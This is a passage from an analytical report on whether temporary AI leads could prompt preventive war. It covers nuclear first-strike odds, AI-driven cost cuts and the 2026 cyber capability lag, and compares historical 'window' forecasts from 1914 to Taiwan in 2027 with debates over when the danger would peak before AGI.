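| Chance of destroying each target | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

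The chances aren't actually independent. If A's sensors can tell B's decoys from real weapons, they can probably do so everywhere, which raises the chance of complete success above the figures in the table. But if B has found a way to fool the sensors, they could miss dozens of weapons at once. Fearon doesn't see how even an AGI could reliably estimate the odds for an operation that has thousands of uncertain steps and can't be rehearsed. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it.

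In the model of preventive war from earlier in this report, A gained 2.3 by attacking instead of waiting when the whole stake was worth 10 and a shift in power was certain. If A would lose an extra 500 from retaliation, or fifty times the value of the stake, it should attack only if it is more than 99.5 per cent sure that there will be no retaliation.

Some strategists think this sets the bar too high. Winter-Levy describes a long-standing American policy of "damage limitation", based on the idea that losing 20 cities would be far worse than losing two. On this view, if the leading country's AI could find most of a rival's weapons, that country could make more credible threats, even if it never meant to carry them out. Most academic specialists disagree, because they think even a small retaliation would be intolerable. If the policy's supporters are right, an AI lead could be useful in a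 crisis long before it made a successful first strike possible.

The United States has had a partial advantage of this kind before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, its navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. According to Winter-Levy, the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the advantage was never enough for a disarming first strike.

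### If progress outruns the countermeasures

All of these countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states can adapt. If it does, dangerous windows could open. He and Lalwani both accept that a sudden leap in AI could change their conclusions. Even then, Winter-Levy expects testing, military doctrine and politics to slow the attacker, but he thinks it is impossible to know by how much.

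Pimpale argues that the leader could also make a rival's countermeasures unaffordable. In his view, nuclear deterrence has lasted because defeating it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can always afford to build more. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the side with the interceptors could outbuild the other. Pimpale imagines a leader with tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and with radar and laser satellites that look for submarines while underwater drones follow them. More accurate missiles would allow smaller warheads, and he thinks the death toll in the target country could fall from tens of millions to tens of thousands.

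His figures don't quite support the conclusion. He expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would lower its price only to $1 million, the same as the missile's, even before B adds any decoys.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would be difficult. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend between about half and two-thirds of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require AI to remove most of the cost of building the rockets. Pimpale thinks AI could remove some of it by making components cheaper. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can sell for over $100,000, though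 its parts may cost only a few thousand.

The bigger difficulty is that the whole system Pimpale describes would take years to build. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its own radar constellation in 2028. A rival seven months behind in AI would soon have models that cut its costs too. The plan works only if the lead lasts about as long as construction, so automated research would probably have to make the lead much larger first. The rival would also see the satellites going up, and fear of being disarmed might lead it to act well before anyone could disarm it.

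A breakthrough that needs only software would give less warning than one that also needs new hardware. A new model might suddenly find most of a rival's mobile launchers in satellite images that the leader already had. That would open the kind of window Winter-Levy worries about, though the rival would still have submarines at sea.

### Smaller stakes

Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival better than they protect a disputed island or border region. Fearon accepts that the first army to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize such territory, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. He also considers a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which AI improves the targeting of American forces in the western Pacific. Those forces could be dispersed and hidden much as nuclear missiles are, but he says the delay while the defender rebuilds its defences could matter here.

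He guesses that AI will favour defenders once both sides have it, since attackers have to cross open ground under better-aimed fire. Weisiger adds that even a decisive victory might achieve little. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the kind of government it wanted.

Fearon seems most troubled by one exception, a one-sided advantage in cyberspace. A state that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications and sensors might gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a short time. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides could break into each other's networks, he thinks war might even become slightly less likely, because neither could be confident that its own weapons would work when needed.

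### The cyber lead of 2026

Cyber capability comes closest so far to a real case of AI giving a temporary military advantage. It needs no factories, and a small team can use it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategists' expectations. The main limit has been a shortage of human experts, which AI can relieve.

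In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how good AI had become at finding software flaws. Pimpale thinks such a skill probably couldn't shut down a nuclear power's early-warning system, but might confuse or delay it. Anthropic restricted access to the model, and OpenAI later restricted access to GPT-6 Astra's cyber features.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag is counted from April, a Chinese model should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. IFP's estimate of an eight-month lag pointed to December.

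The public evidence doesn't settle whether a Chinese open-weight model matched Mythos Preview on time. Kimi K3's weak results in cyber tasks date from July, before the forecast period began. Z.ai's later delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 suggests that Chinese models were becoming dangerous enough to worry their own developers, but it doesn't show how those models compared with Mythos Preview. The estimate also covers only open-weight models, and a Chinese laboratory or intelligence agency could have reached the same level without publishing anything.

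A Chinese model that matched Mythos Preview wouldn't have ended the American lead, because American companies had released stronger models by then. It would have ended only the period in which nobody in China could find the flaws that Mythos Preview could. How much that matters depends on how many of those flaws remain. If defenders with early access repair half of the remaining flaws every three months, about 40 per cent are left after four months and about 20 per cent after seven, so three more months of lead would halve the number the follower could exploit when it caught up.

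Limiting access therefore gives defenders time if the people who maintain vulnerable systems have access. It also concentrates the ability to attack in the same small group. When a government with early access finds a flaw in software that both it and its rival use, it has to choose between repairing the flaw and keeping it secret for an attack. Repairing it protects the leader after its lead ends, but also protects the rival now.

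AI was already helping defenders by the summer. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Hugging Face detected the intruders almost at once with the help of its own AI agents. The article predicts that AI will favour attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. According to the RAND study of future warfare, AI could give defenders that long-term advantage by writing software with far fewer flaws to begin with, although an AI security system could itself become a target. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* reviews nine arguments that AI favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and finds no single answer.

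If new models favor attackers in the short term, the months after a model appears are the most useful to an attacker, and each new model could open another such period. An intelligence agency that had used Mythos Preview to get into a rival's networks would want to keep it secret, because the rival would close the way in as soon as it found out. So even if no such attack ever becomes public, that will be weak evidence that none happened.

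## Past forecasts of dangerous periods, and what states did

Since about 1900, officials have repeatedly named a year, or a short run of years, in which a changing balance of power would make an attack likely. They can be wrong about when the balance will shift, or right about the shift but wrong that anyone will attack because of it. Measuring leads in AI more accurately would help only with predicting when the balance will shift.

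### Germany before 1914

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's naval building programme from 1897, forecast a dangerous period for his own fleet. He wanted enough battleships that Britain would not risk fighting them. Until he had them, the fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to defend itself, and he called these years the "danger zone". He feared a repeat of 1807, when the Royal Navy bombarded Copenhagen and took away the fleet of neutral Denmark.

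German planners first hoped to be through the danger zone by about 1905, but in 1909 Tirpitz told a meeting of senior officials that it would last another five or six years. Britain had responded to the German naval buildup by building ships faster, and in 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete. When war began in 1914, Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers and Germany had 17.

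Britain never attacked the German fleet while it was growing. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that Britain should do to the German fleet what it had done to the Danish one, and the king reportedly told him he must be mad. The danger of an attack therefore had some basis, but Britain could stay ahead by building more ships, which cost far less than a war.

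Germany, by contrast, declared war on Russia on 1 August 1914, after its army had forecast that its chance of winning would soon pass. Earlier that year Russia had adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917, and it was using French loans to build railways that would bring troops to the German border sooner. Germany planned to beat France before Russia was ready to fight, so faster Russian mobilisation threatened the plan. That spring Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the foreign minister that Russia would finish arming in two or three years, and urged a war while Germany could still win it.

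Nobody can say whether Russia would have been as strong in 1917 as Moltke feared, because by then the war had brought down the Russian monarchy. It is also hard to say how much the forecast mattered compared with the assassination at Sarajevo and Germany's promise to support Austria. Germany had a better opportunity in 1905, when Russia, France's main ally, had just lost a war to Japan and faced a revolution at home. Russia could barely have helped France, yet Germany didn't attack. Someone who looked only at the military balance would have expected war in 1905, nine years before it began.

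### Japan in 1941

In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and soon stopped selling it oil. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had reserves for perhaps two years, or less if it went to war. Given what American shipyards were building, its naval planners also expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in 1941 to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, just over four months after the freeze.

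The planners were broadly right about the balance, and Japan did what the theory of preventive war predicts. It still lost the war and its empire within four years. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned the prime minister that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would come afterwards. Japan's leaders took the gamble because they saw the alternative as withdrawing from China under American pressure, which they considered intolerable. To predict the attack, a forecaster would have needed to know how they saw that alternative as well as how many ships each side had.

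On the American side, General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the forces in the Philippines, did not expect an attack before April 1942, by which time he hoped to have many more bombers and trained troops. Japan attacked the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor. The expected reinforcements had given Japan a reason to attack before they arrived.

### The American nuclear monopoly

In 1945 the United States became the only country with atomic bombs. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviet Union would most probably build one by mid-1953 and could not do so before mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the most probable date and ten months before the earliest one. The CIA was still circulating the same estimate on 20 September.

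The analysts knew little about the Soviet programme and relied heavily on guesses about its uranium supply. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American bomb project, had expected the monopoly to last as long as 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz thought a determined country would need about five, which was close. A government would have had trouble telling in advance which forecast to believe, since Groves knew more secrets and the physicists understood more of the science.

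Some Americans wanted to use the nuclear advantage before it faded. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace. The government disowned his speech, and the air force suspended the head of its war college for recommending an attack on Soviet nuclear sites. By then the monopoly was over, but the Soviet Union had only a few bombs and no good way of delivering them to America. According to Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, calls for a preventive strike continued into the 1950s.

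The monopoly also gave the United States less military advantage than it might seem. In mid-1948 the country had only about 50 bombs. A military study the following spring examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that this would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor keep its army out of Western Europe. Officials also doubted that the American public would accept an unprovoked attack. So even knowing exactly when the Soviet Union would get the bomb would have been little help in predicting war.

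### Forecasts of Soviet superiority

In April 1950 a group of American officials led by Paul Nitze finished NSC-68, a secret paper on policy towards the Soviet Union. NSC-68 estimated that the Soviets would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs that summer and 200 by mid-1954, enough to seriously damage the United States in a surprise attack. Officials came to call 1954 the "year of maximum danger". After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, they moved up the deadline for American rearmament to 1952.

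The estimate of Soviet bombs was fairly accurate. Historians now put the 1954 stockpile at about 150. But the United States had about 1,700 by then, and the Soviet Union was only beginning to build bombers that could reach America and return. No attack came in 1954. American military spending had roughly tripled in the meantime, so a believer in the forecast could claim that acting on it had removed the danger. President Eisenhower had stopped planning around a single year because he expected the rivalry to last for decades.

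The next alarm came in 1957, when the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy, according to Minval.az. The Air Force based its forecast on estimates of what Soviet factories could produce. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers, though it probably had about four.

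The temporary lead thus went to the United States, not to the Soviet Union as the Air Force had forecast. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, worked out how a small surprise attack might destroy the Soviet nuclear forces on the ground. President Kennedy didn't order it. Planners could not promise to destroy every weapon, and the few that survived could have killed millions of Americans.

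In the late 1970s, many American strategists came to believe that the United States would soon face a "window of vulnerability". Air & Space Forces Magazine described the fear that a Soviet first strike could, in theory, destroy almost all American silo-based missiles. Ronald Reagan used the idea in his 1980 campaign. But Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) found that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missile force and that the window never existed.

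Even an accurate Soviet missile force would not have made an attack attractive, because about half of America's strategic warheads were on submarines. The idea of the window was also purely Western, and Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out that no Soviet authority could be cited in support of it. Soviet leaders feared an American first strike, and the KGB ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of one. In November 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed some Soviet leaders, though historians disagree about how much. If the early 1980s were dangerous, it was probably not for the reason American officials had forecast.

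### Taiwan and 2027

The most prominent current forecast is about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the American commander in the region, told senators that the threat could materialise within six years. People in Washington began to call this period the "Davidson window", according to Fox News' *US intel finds no China plan invade Taiwan 2027 despite military buildup*. In February 2023 William Burns, the CIA director, said that Xi Jinping had told his armed forces to be ready by 2027, an order China has never publicly confirmed. In December 2025 the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* concluded that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

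Burns and the Pentagon were describing when China would be able to invade, but many people took 2027 as the year it would invade. In March 2026, American intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders don't plan to invade in 2027 and have no "fixed timeline" for unification, according to *U.S. Intelligence* (Liang, 2026). They also thought Chinese officials saw an amphibious invasion as extremely difficult and likely to fail.

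The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) noted that the public version of the assessment gave little of the reasoning behind it, and The Washington Times (2026) reported that some China experts considered it faulty. Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) pointed out that China was holding frequent military drills around the island at the time. However, the drills are weak evidence against the assessment, because an army can prepare for a war that its leaders don't intend to start.

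By October 2026, American officials thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). One reason was that China's armed forces were behind schedule. An anti-corruption campaign had left the normally seven-member military commission with only two active members, including Xi, and the army's exercises in 2025 had been smaller than in previous years. Less than a year earlier, the Pentagon had called Chinese progress "steady".

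The officials also thought Beijing wanted to see who would win Taiwan's 2028 election. They thought China might increasingly consider force if the Democratic Progressive Party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity from China, won a fourth term in a row. One of them expected 2028 to become "pretty sporty". The forecast period of danger has therefore moved at least a year later.

A country whose army is getting stronger usually has a reason to wait. For 2027 to be a window of opportunity in the sense used in this report, China would have to expect its chances to get worse afterwards, perhaps because Taiwan and the United States were rearming. A readiness date doesn't show whether China expects this, so a forecaster would have to ask what Chinese leaders expect the balance to be in 2032.

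### Wrong about the date, or wrong about the attack

| Forecast | What happened to the balance | Whether the attack came |
|---|---|---|
| British attack in Tirpitz's danger zone | Britain kept its lead | No |
| Russia too strong for Germany by 1917 | Unknown, because war came first | Yes, by Germany in 1914 |
| Japan's decline against the United States after 1941 | Shifted about as forecast | Yes, by Japan in 1941 |
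| End of the American nuclear monopoly in 1953 | Shifted almost four years early | No |
| Soviet attack around 1954 | Soviet stockpile grew almost as forecast, but the United States stayed far ahead | No |
| Soviet lead in missiles by 1960 | The United States was ahead | No |
| Window of vulnerability in the early 1980s | The Soviet force was weaker than forecast | No |
| Chinese readiness to take Taiwan by 2027 | Preparations delayed | Not by late 2026 |

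The Soviet bomb came earlier than forecast, the missiles came later, and Tirpitz's safe period never came, so an analyst can't correct a forecast by always adding or subtracting a couple of years. Even accurate dates might not have helped much. The forecast of Soviet bombs for 1954 was the best of the Cold War estimates in the table, and no attack followed it.

Germany and Japan were forecasting their own decline when they attacked. The United States also foresaw the end of its nuclear monopoly but did not attack, so the theory's prediction came true in two of those three cases. In the other four completed cases, officials forecast an opportunity for a rival, and the rival never took it. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation for the pattern is that a government knows how much it fears its own decline but has to guess how a rival sees an opportunity. It may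 assume that the rival thinks about missile silos the way its own planners do.

### Larger samples

Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of opportunity* (1984) compares historical cases to examine whether states attack while they hold a temporary advantage, and scholars usually cite it for its sceptical answer. A few well-chosen cases can refute the claim that states always attack when their advantage is about to fade, but they can't show how much more likely an attack becomes, because that requires a comparison with ordinary periods.

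In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson built a statistical model to predict each state's future power. They needed predictions because the theory of preventive war is about how strong others expected a state to become, while researchers can observe only how strong it was in a given year. They used the model to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war against each possible opponent, and found that opponents were more likely to start a war when that chance was about to rise.

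This is good evidence that expected shifts in power make war more likely, and it does not depend on what leaders said about their motives. But war between any particular pair of states is rare. Suppose two rivals have a 1 in 1,000 chance of going to war in a normal year, and an expected shift in power triples it. That is a large increase, but 997 of every 1,000 years with an expected shift would still pass without a war, so someone who forecast an attack every time would almost always be wrong.

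The model also measures what a well-informed observer could have expected, which may differ from what leaders believed. In 1957, a model using correct data would have predicted no Soviet lead in missiles, but the US Air Force expected a large one. The study would miss some of the danger if leaders acted on mistaken beliefs about the future.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are a closer comparison with AI, because a rival can attack them before they are finished. Fuhrmann, writing in about 2012, counted more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state had targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars that had started for other reasons. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi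 facilities in 1991.

Attacks outside a war were much rarer. The clearest examples are Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and of a Syrian reactor at al Kibar in 2007. Governments more often considered an attack and didn't carry it out. Kennedy's advisers discussed using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's programme before its first test in 1964. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant, but Washington did not agree.

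Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state had attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, to find out what makes such attacks more likely. A history of violent conflict between the two states was a strong predictor, with a coefficient of 2.845 (standard error 1.006) in their statistical model. Other researchers later obtained the same figures from the original data. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the effect is fairly certain to be positive, but its size is uncertain.

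States were also more likely to be attacked if they were dictatorships rather than democracies, or if their foreign policy differed greatly from the attacker's. These patterns suggest that attackers care about what a particular rival would do with the bomb. Israel bombed the reactor in Iraq, which it had fought, but left Algeria's programme alone. Algeria may also have wanted a bomb, but it had never fought a major war with Israel.

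The evidence is less clear on whether the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks. In the 2009 version of their paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither seemed to. Yet in Fuhrmann's own case histories, the United States held back from attacking China and North Korea because of the likely military consequences, and India held back partly for fear of condemnation. The findings may differ because the statistics count attacks that governments seriously considered together with attacks they carried out. The likely consequences might not stop officials from drawing up a plan but still stop a president from approving it.

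In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites, and nine days later the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The attacks fit the earlier pattern in most respects. Iran was an authoritarian state without nuclear weapons, and it had exchanged direct strikes with Israel the year before. But Fuhrmann had thought Iran a much harder target than Iraq or Syria, because an attacker would probably have to destroy half a dozen facilities, whereas Israel had earlier needed to destroy only one.

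The timing of the attack would have been hard to forecast from Iran's nuclear programme alone. Israel said that Iran was close to a bomb, while American intelligence had assessed in March that Iran was not building one. Israel also had an opportunity that had little to do with that programme. In autumn 2024 it had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran had counted on to retaliate. The opportunity was temporary because Iran could be expected to repair its defences and rearm Hezbollah.

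Published estimates of how far the 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to two years. By March 2026 Israel and the United States were at war with Iran, and Trump postponed a summit with Xi because of it, according to The Star. The strikes had not settled the conflict, whatever part the nuclear programme played in the later war.

### The missing cases

According to Levy, historians have found preventive reasoning behind many decisions for war. A forecaster can't infer from this how often a window leads to war. Suppose that 200 windows opened over some period and 10 led to an attack. There were 40 wars in all, and in another 10 of them the attacker had different motives but later claimed that it had faced a closing window. A historian who studied the 40 wars and accepted those claims would find a window in half of them, even though only one window in 20 led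 to war.

Windows that did not lead to attacks are also harder to find. If historians know about only 50 of the 200 windows, including all 10 that led to attacks, they will conclude that one window in five leads to an attack, when the real rate is one in 20. Historians write about Germany's opportunity in 1905 largely because war broke out in 1914. There were probably other years in which one state could have gained by attacking another but no official wrote a memo about it.

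Fuhrmann and Kreps partly solve this problem by studying attacks that governments considered and rejected. But this method works only where someone kept a record and later released it. American archives are more open than Chinese or Soviet ones, so plans rejected in Beijing and Moscow are more likely to be missing from the data.

Leaders also have a reason to describe their wars as preventive, because a government that says it had to act before it was too late sounds less guilty than one that says it wanted territory. In 1918 Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, Germany's chancellor in 1914, said privately that the war had in a sense been preventive. This could be an honest account, an excuse, or both. Plans and letters from before the war are better evidence, as are Moltke's remarks from the spring of 1914.

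In other cases, the attacker sincerely expects a power shift that isn't coming. Before invading Iraq in 2003, American leaders argued that they could not wait for proof that Iraq was building nuclear weapons. Investigators later found that it had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. Such mistakes fit Debs and Monteiro's model of secret arming, which they also discuss in *When do power shifts lead to war*. A study of only real power shifts would leave out these wars, which a forecaster would very much want to predict.

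The theory can also influence which facts historians collect. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, a history of alarm about nuclear weapons, describes evidence and theory as shaping each other. A historian who expects to find windows will read a general's complaint about a rival's new railways as a motive for war, when the general may have been arguing for a bigger budget.

### How far the cases apply to AI

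The estimates of Soviet strength went wrong in ways that could easily happen with AI. The US Air Force counted what Soviet factories could build and assumed they would build it. An analyst who counts a country's chips and assumes it will use them all to train one frontier model would make the same mistake. The *Foreign Policy* article that Minval.az summarises also cites the missile gap to argue that comparing models is the wrong way to judge the AI race. The CIA made the opposite error when it estimated the date of the first Soviet bomb, which shows that a secret programme with good spies can finish years earlier than expected.

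The record also partly supports Burdette and Demelash's view that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Israel was the only country in the region with nuclear weapons when it bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria and later attacked Iran, and it was trying to keep others from getting them. Egypt planned to attack Israel's own reactor in 1967, before Israel's nuclear force was established, but didn't carry out the attack. The American monopoly of the 1940s is a counterexample, because the United States let it end without going to war.

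The Israeli cases don't apply directly to the United States and China. Israel's targets had no nuclear weapons, and two of them were relying mainly on a single building to develop them. China can retaliate against American cities. Fuhrmann mentions only one attack on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's reactor in 1991 and missed. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China had few weapons, but decided against it.

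Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 is relevant to export controls on chips because the American oil embargo created the deadline that Japan then tried to beat. The comparison is limited, because Japan's fleet would eventually have stopped moving without oil, whereas losing American chips would slow China's AI companies but leave its armed forces working as well as before. A chip embargo would be more like the oil embargo if Chinese leaders came to believe that falling behind in AI meant losing everything.

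AI leads are shorter than most of the windows in these cases, but they may still last long enough for a government to decide to attack. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor just over four months after its assets were frozen, and Israel bombed the Syrian reactor about six months after it obtained photographs of the inside. China has trailed the United States in AI by about seven months, which is longer than either interval. However, Japan and Israel already had the forces they needed, and a state that first had to turn a new model into a weapon would take longer.

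States may also use cyber sabotage against AI programmes, a kind of attack that these lists mostly leave out. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant in Natanz. Experts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted responsibility. Fuhrmann's list of attacks doesn't include it, and it didn't start a war. A state worried about a rival's AI programme could try something similar against a data centre, at much lower risk than bombing it. The small number of past peacetime air strikes is therefore a poor guide to how often states would sabotage each other's AI.

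## When the danger would be greatest on the way to advanced AI

A state could attack a rival's AI programme years before it succeeds, shortly before, or soon afterwards, and researchers disagree about which is most likely. Suppose state A will develop AGI in January and state B will follow in August. If the main danger is the two states misjudging each other during the long run-up to AGI, the risk could peak several years earlier. If it is B taking its last chance to stop A, the risk peaks in the autumn before A succeeds. If it is A fighting to keep its monopoly, the risk peaks between January and August. There may also be no peak, because nuclear weapons deter an attack throughout or power shifts too gradually to provoke one.

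No state has yet gone to war over AGI, so all of these answers are judgements based on theory and the history of other weapons.

### A long approach or a fast one

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing for Perry World House, thinks the danger will be greatest in the "pre-AGI zone". By AGI she means a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields, which in 2025 she assumed was 15 to 30 years away. Until it arrives, states will know that something important is coming but not how close their rivals are to it. She applies Robert Jervis's security dilemma, in which a state that tries to make itself safer makes others feel less safe. If one state can't tell whether a rival's new system is meant for defence or attack, it assumes the worst and arms itself. The rival then does the same, and each may come to fear that waiting means facing a stronger enemy.

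She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. The uncertainty could be worse with AI, because analysts can't count improvements in private code and data as they can count missiles. Companies also do most of the work on AI, so a misjudgement by one of them could start an escalation that neither government wanted. Either side might attack in such a period, since both are guessing. A plausible warning sign would be companies publishing less about their models while the two governments' estimates of each other diverge.

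Kreps therefore thinks it might be safer to reach AGI quickly, provided rivals can follow each other's progress through published tests and signs such as energy use. She expects AGI to help governments predict how an enemy would react to sanctions or a blockade. Rivals could build separate forecasting systems but agree on how to test them, so that they disagree less about where a crisis is heading. She admits that a state betting on a temporary advantage may prefer secrecy, which could put its more open rival at a disadvantage.

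Her argument deals better with misunderstanding than with the commitment problem, which can cause a war between states that understand each other perfectly. Transparency can then make war more or less likely, depending on what the leader would have done without it. In the worked example from earlier in this report, at a war cost of 2, the leader attacks if it thinks a harmful shift in power is more than about 15 per cent likely. If it puts the chance at 10 per cent, it waits, but if it could see exactly what its rival was doing, it would attack in the one case in ten in which the shift was really coming. If it puts the chance at 20 per cent, it attacks, and seeing clearly would prevent the war in four cases out of five.

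Uncertainty may push leaders towards war or deter them from it. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure to act especially strong. But it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the same Perry World House collection as Kreps that the speed of an uncontrolled race is itself dangerous. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people can. Companies and governments competing at that pace have a reason to skimp on safety. As evidence, he notes that outside testing of new models typically lasted from a few days to a few weeks by 2025, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes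 held back a finished model for many months.

Two of the crises Brundage foresees are wars between states. One is a "flash war", the military equivalent of the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated forces react to each other so quickly that they do serious harm before people can intervene. The other is an attack by a state that believes its rival is about to gain an intolerable advantage, such as the ability to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Brundage calls this attack pre-emptive, though it is preventive in the sense used here. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop deterrence and ways of talking to each other. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, so a government might believe it had almost no time to act.

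A preventive war would mainly tempt the side that is behind. A flash war could start without either side being tempted to attack or having a lead, so a forecast of AI leads would not predict it. The warning signs would be armies handing more decisions to AI and companies testing their models less. By late 2026 the evidence on testing was mixed, since ChinaTalk reported that Anthropic and OpenAI often held back their most capable models for months.

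The main weakness in Brundage's case is that armies may adopt AI much more slowly than companies improve it. If an air force needs a year to install a new model, the balance of power won't shift every few weeks, even if models change that often. He accepts that procurement rules, caution and a preference for human control may slow adoption, but he expects competition to make the delays intolerable.

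The disagreement between Kreps and Brundage depends partly on how much a faster race raises the risk in each year. If the chance of war is 0.5 per cent a year and the approach to AGI lasts 20 years, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent. Reaching AGI in five years at the same yearly risk would cut the total to about 2.5 per cent. But if the rush raised the yearly risk to 2 per cent, the total would be about 9.6 per cent, so the faster approach would be no safer. Kreps's case also depends on the race staying fairly transparent, which is doubtful if each side thinks secrecy will help it win.

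Their dates also differ by more than a decade. If Brundage is right about 2027, there won't be a long period before advanced AI for states to shorten. But Kreps's definition of AGI is demanding, and a system that could do most office work might not meet it.

### The last months before a rival's breakthrough

People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that if this is true and China knows it, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States succeeds. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes a similar argument and estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a country that develops superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. Nobody could force a country with that advantage to keep treaties it had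 signed earlier, so its rivals couldn't rely on a promise of good behaviour.

The follower would attack only if it believed that the leader's success would leave it nearly powerless, that success was close, and that force could still prevent it. IAPS considers the case in which China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence and nobody else has anything similar. On this view, China is the more likely attacker because it is behind.

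A Chinese breakthrough could put the United States in the same position. In August, CNAS (2026) recommended that the US government rehearse a decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to do it. American analysts have also discussed striking Chinese data centres before China gets AGI, in case it makes a surprise breakthrough. But CNAS also recommended preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China got it first. A follower that expects to copy the technology has less reason to fight.

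One possible sign of this period is that a government takes over its companies' most advanced AI work and makes it secret. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Rendall and colleagues don't yet see secrecy or technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, which suggests that neither the US nor China believes it is in the final months.

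The biggest difficulty is knowing when the most dangerous months have come. A rival can try to attack a country before it builds its first nuclear weapon, which is a fairly clear threshold. AGI has no agreed threshold, so a trailing rival that waits for better evidence may wait until an attack would no longer work.

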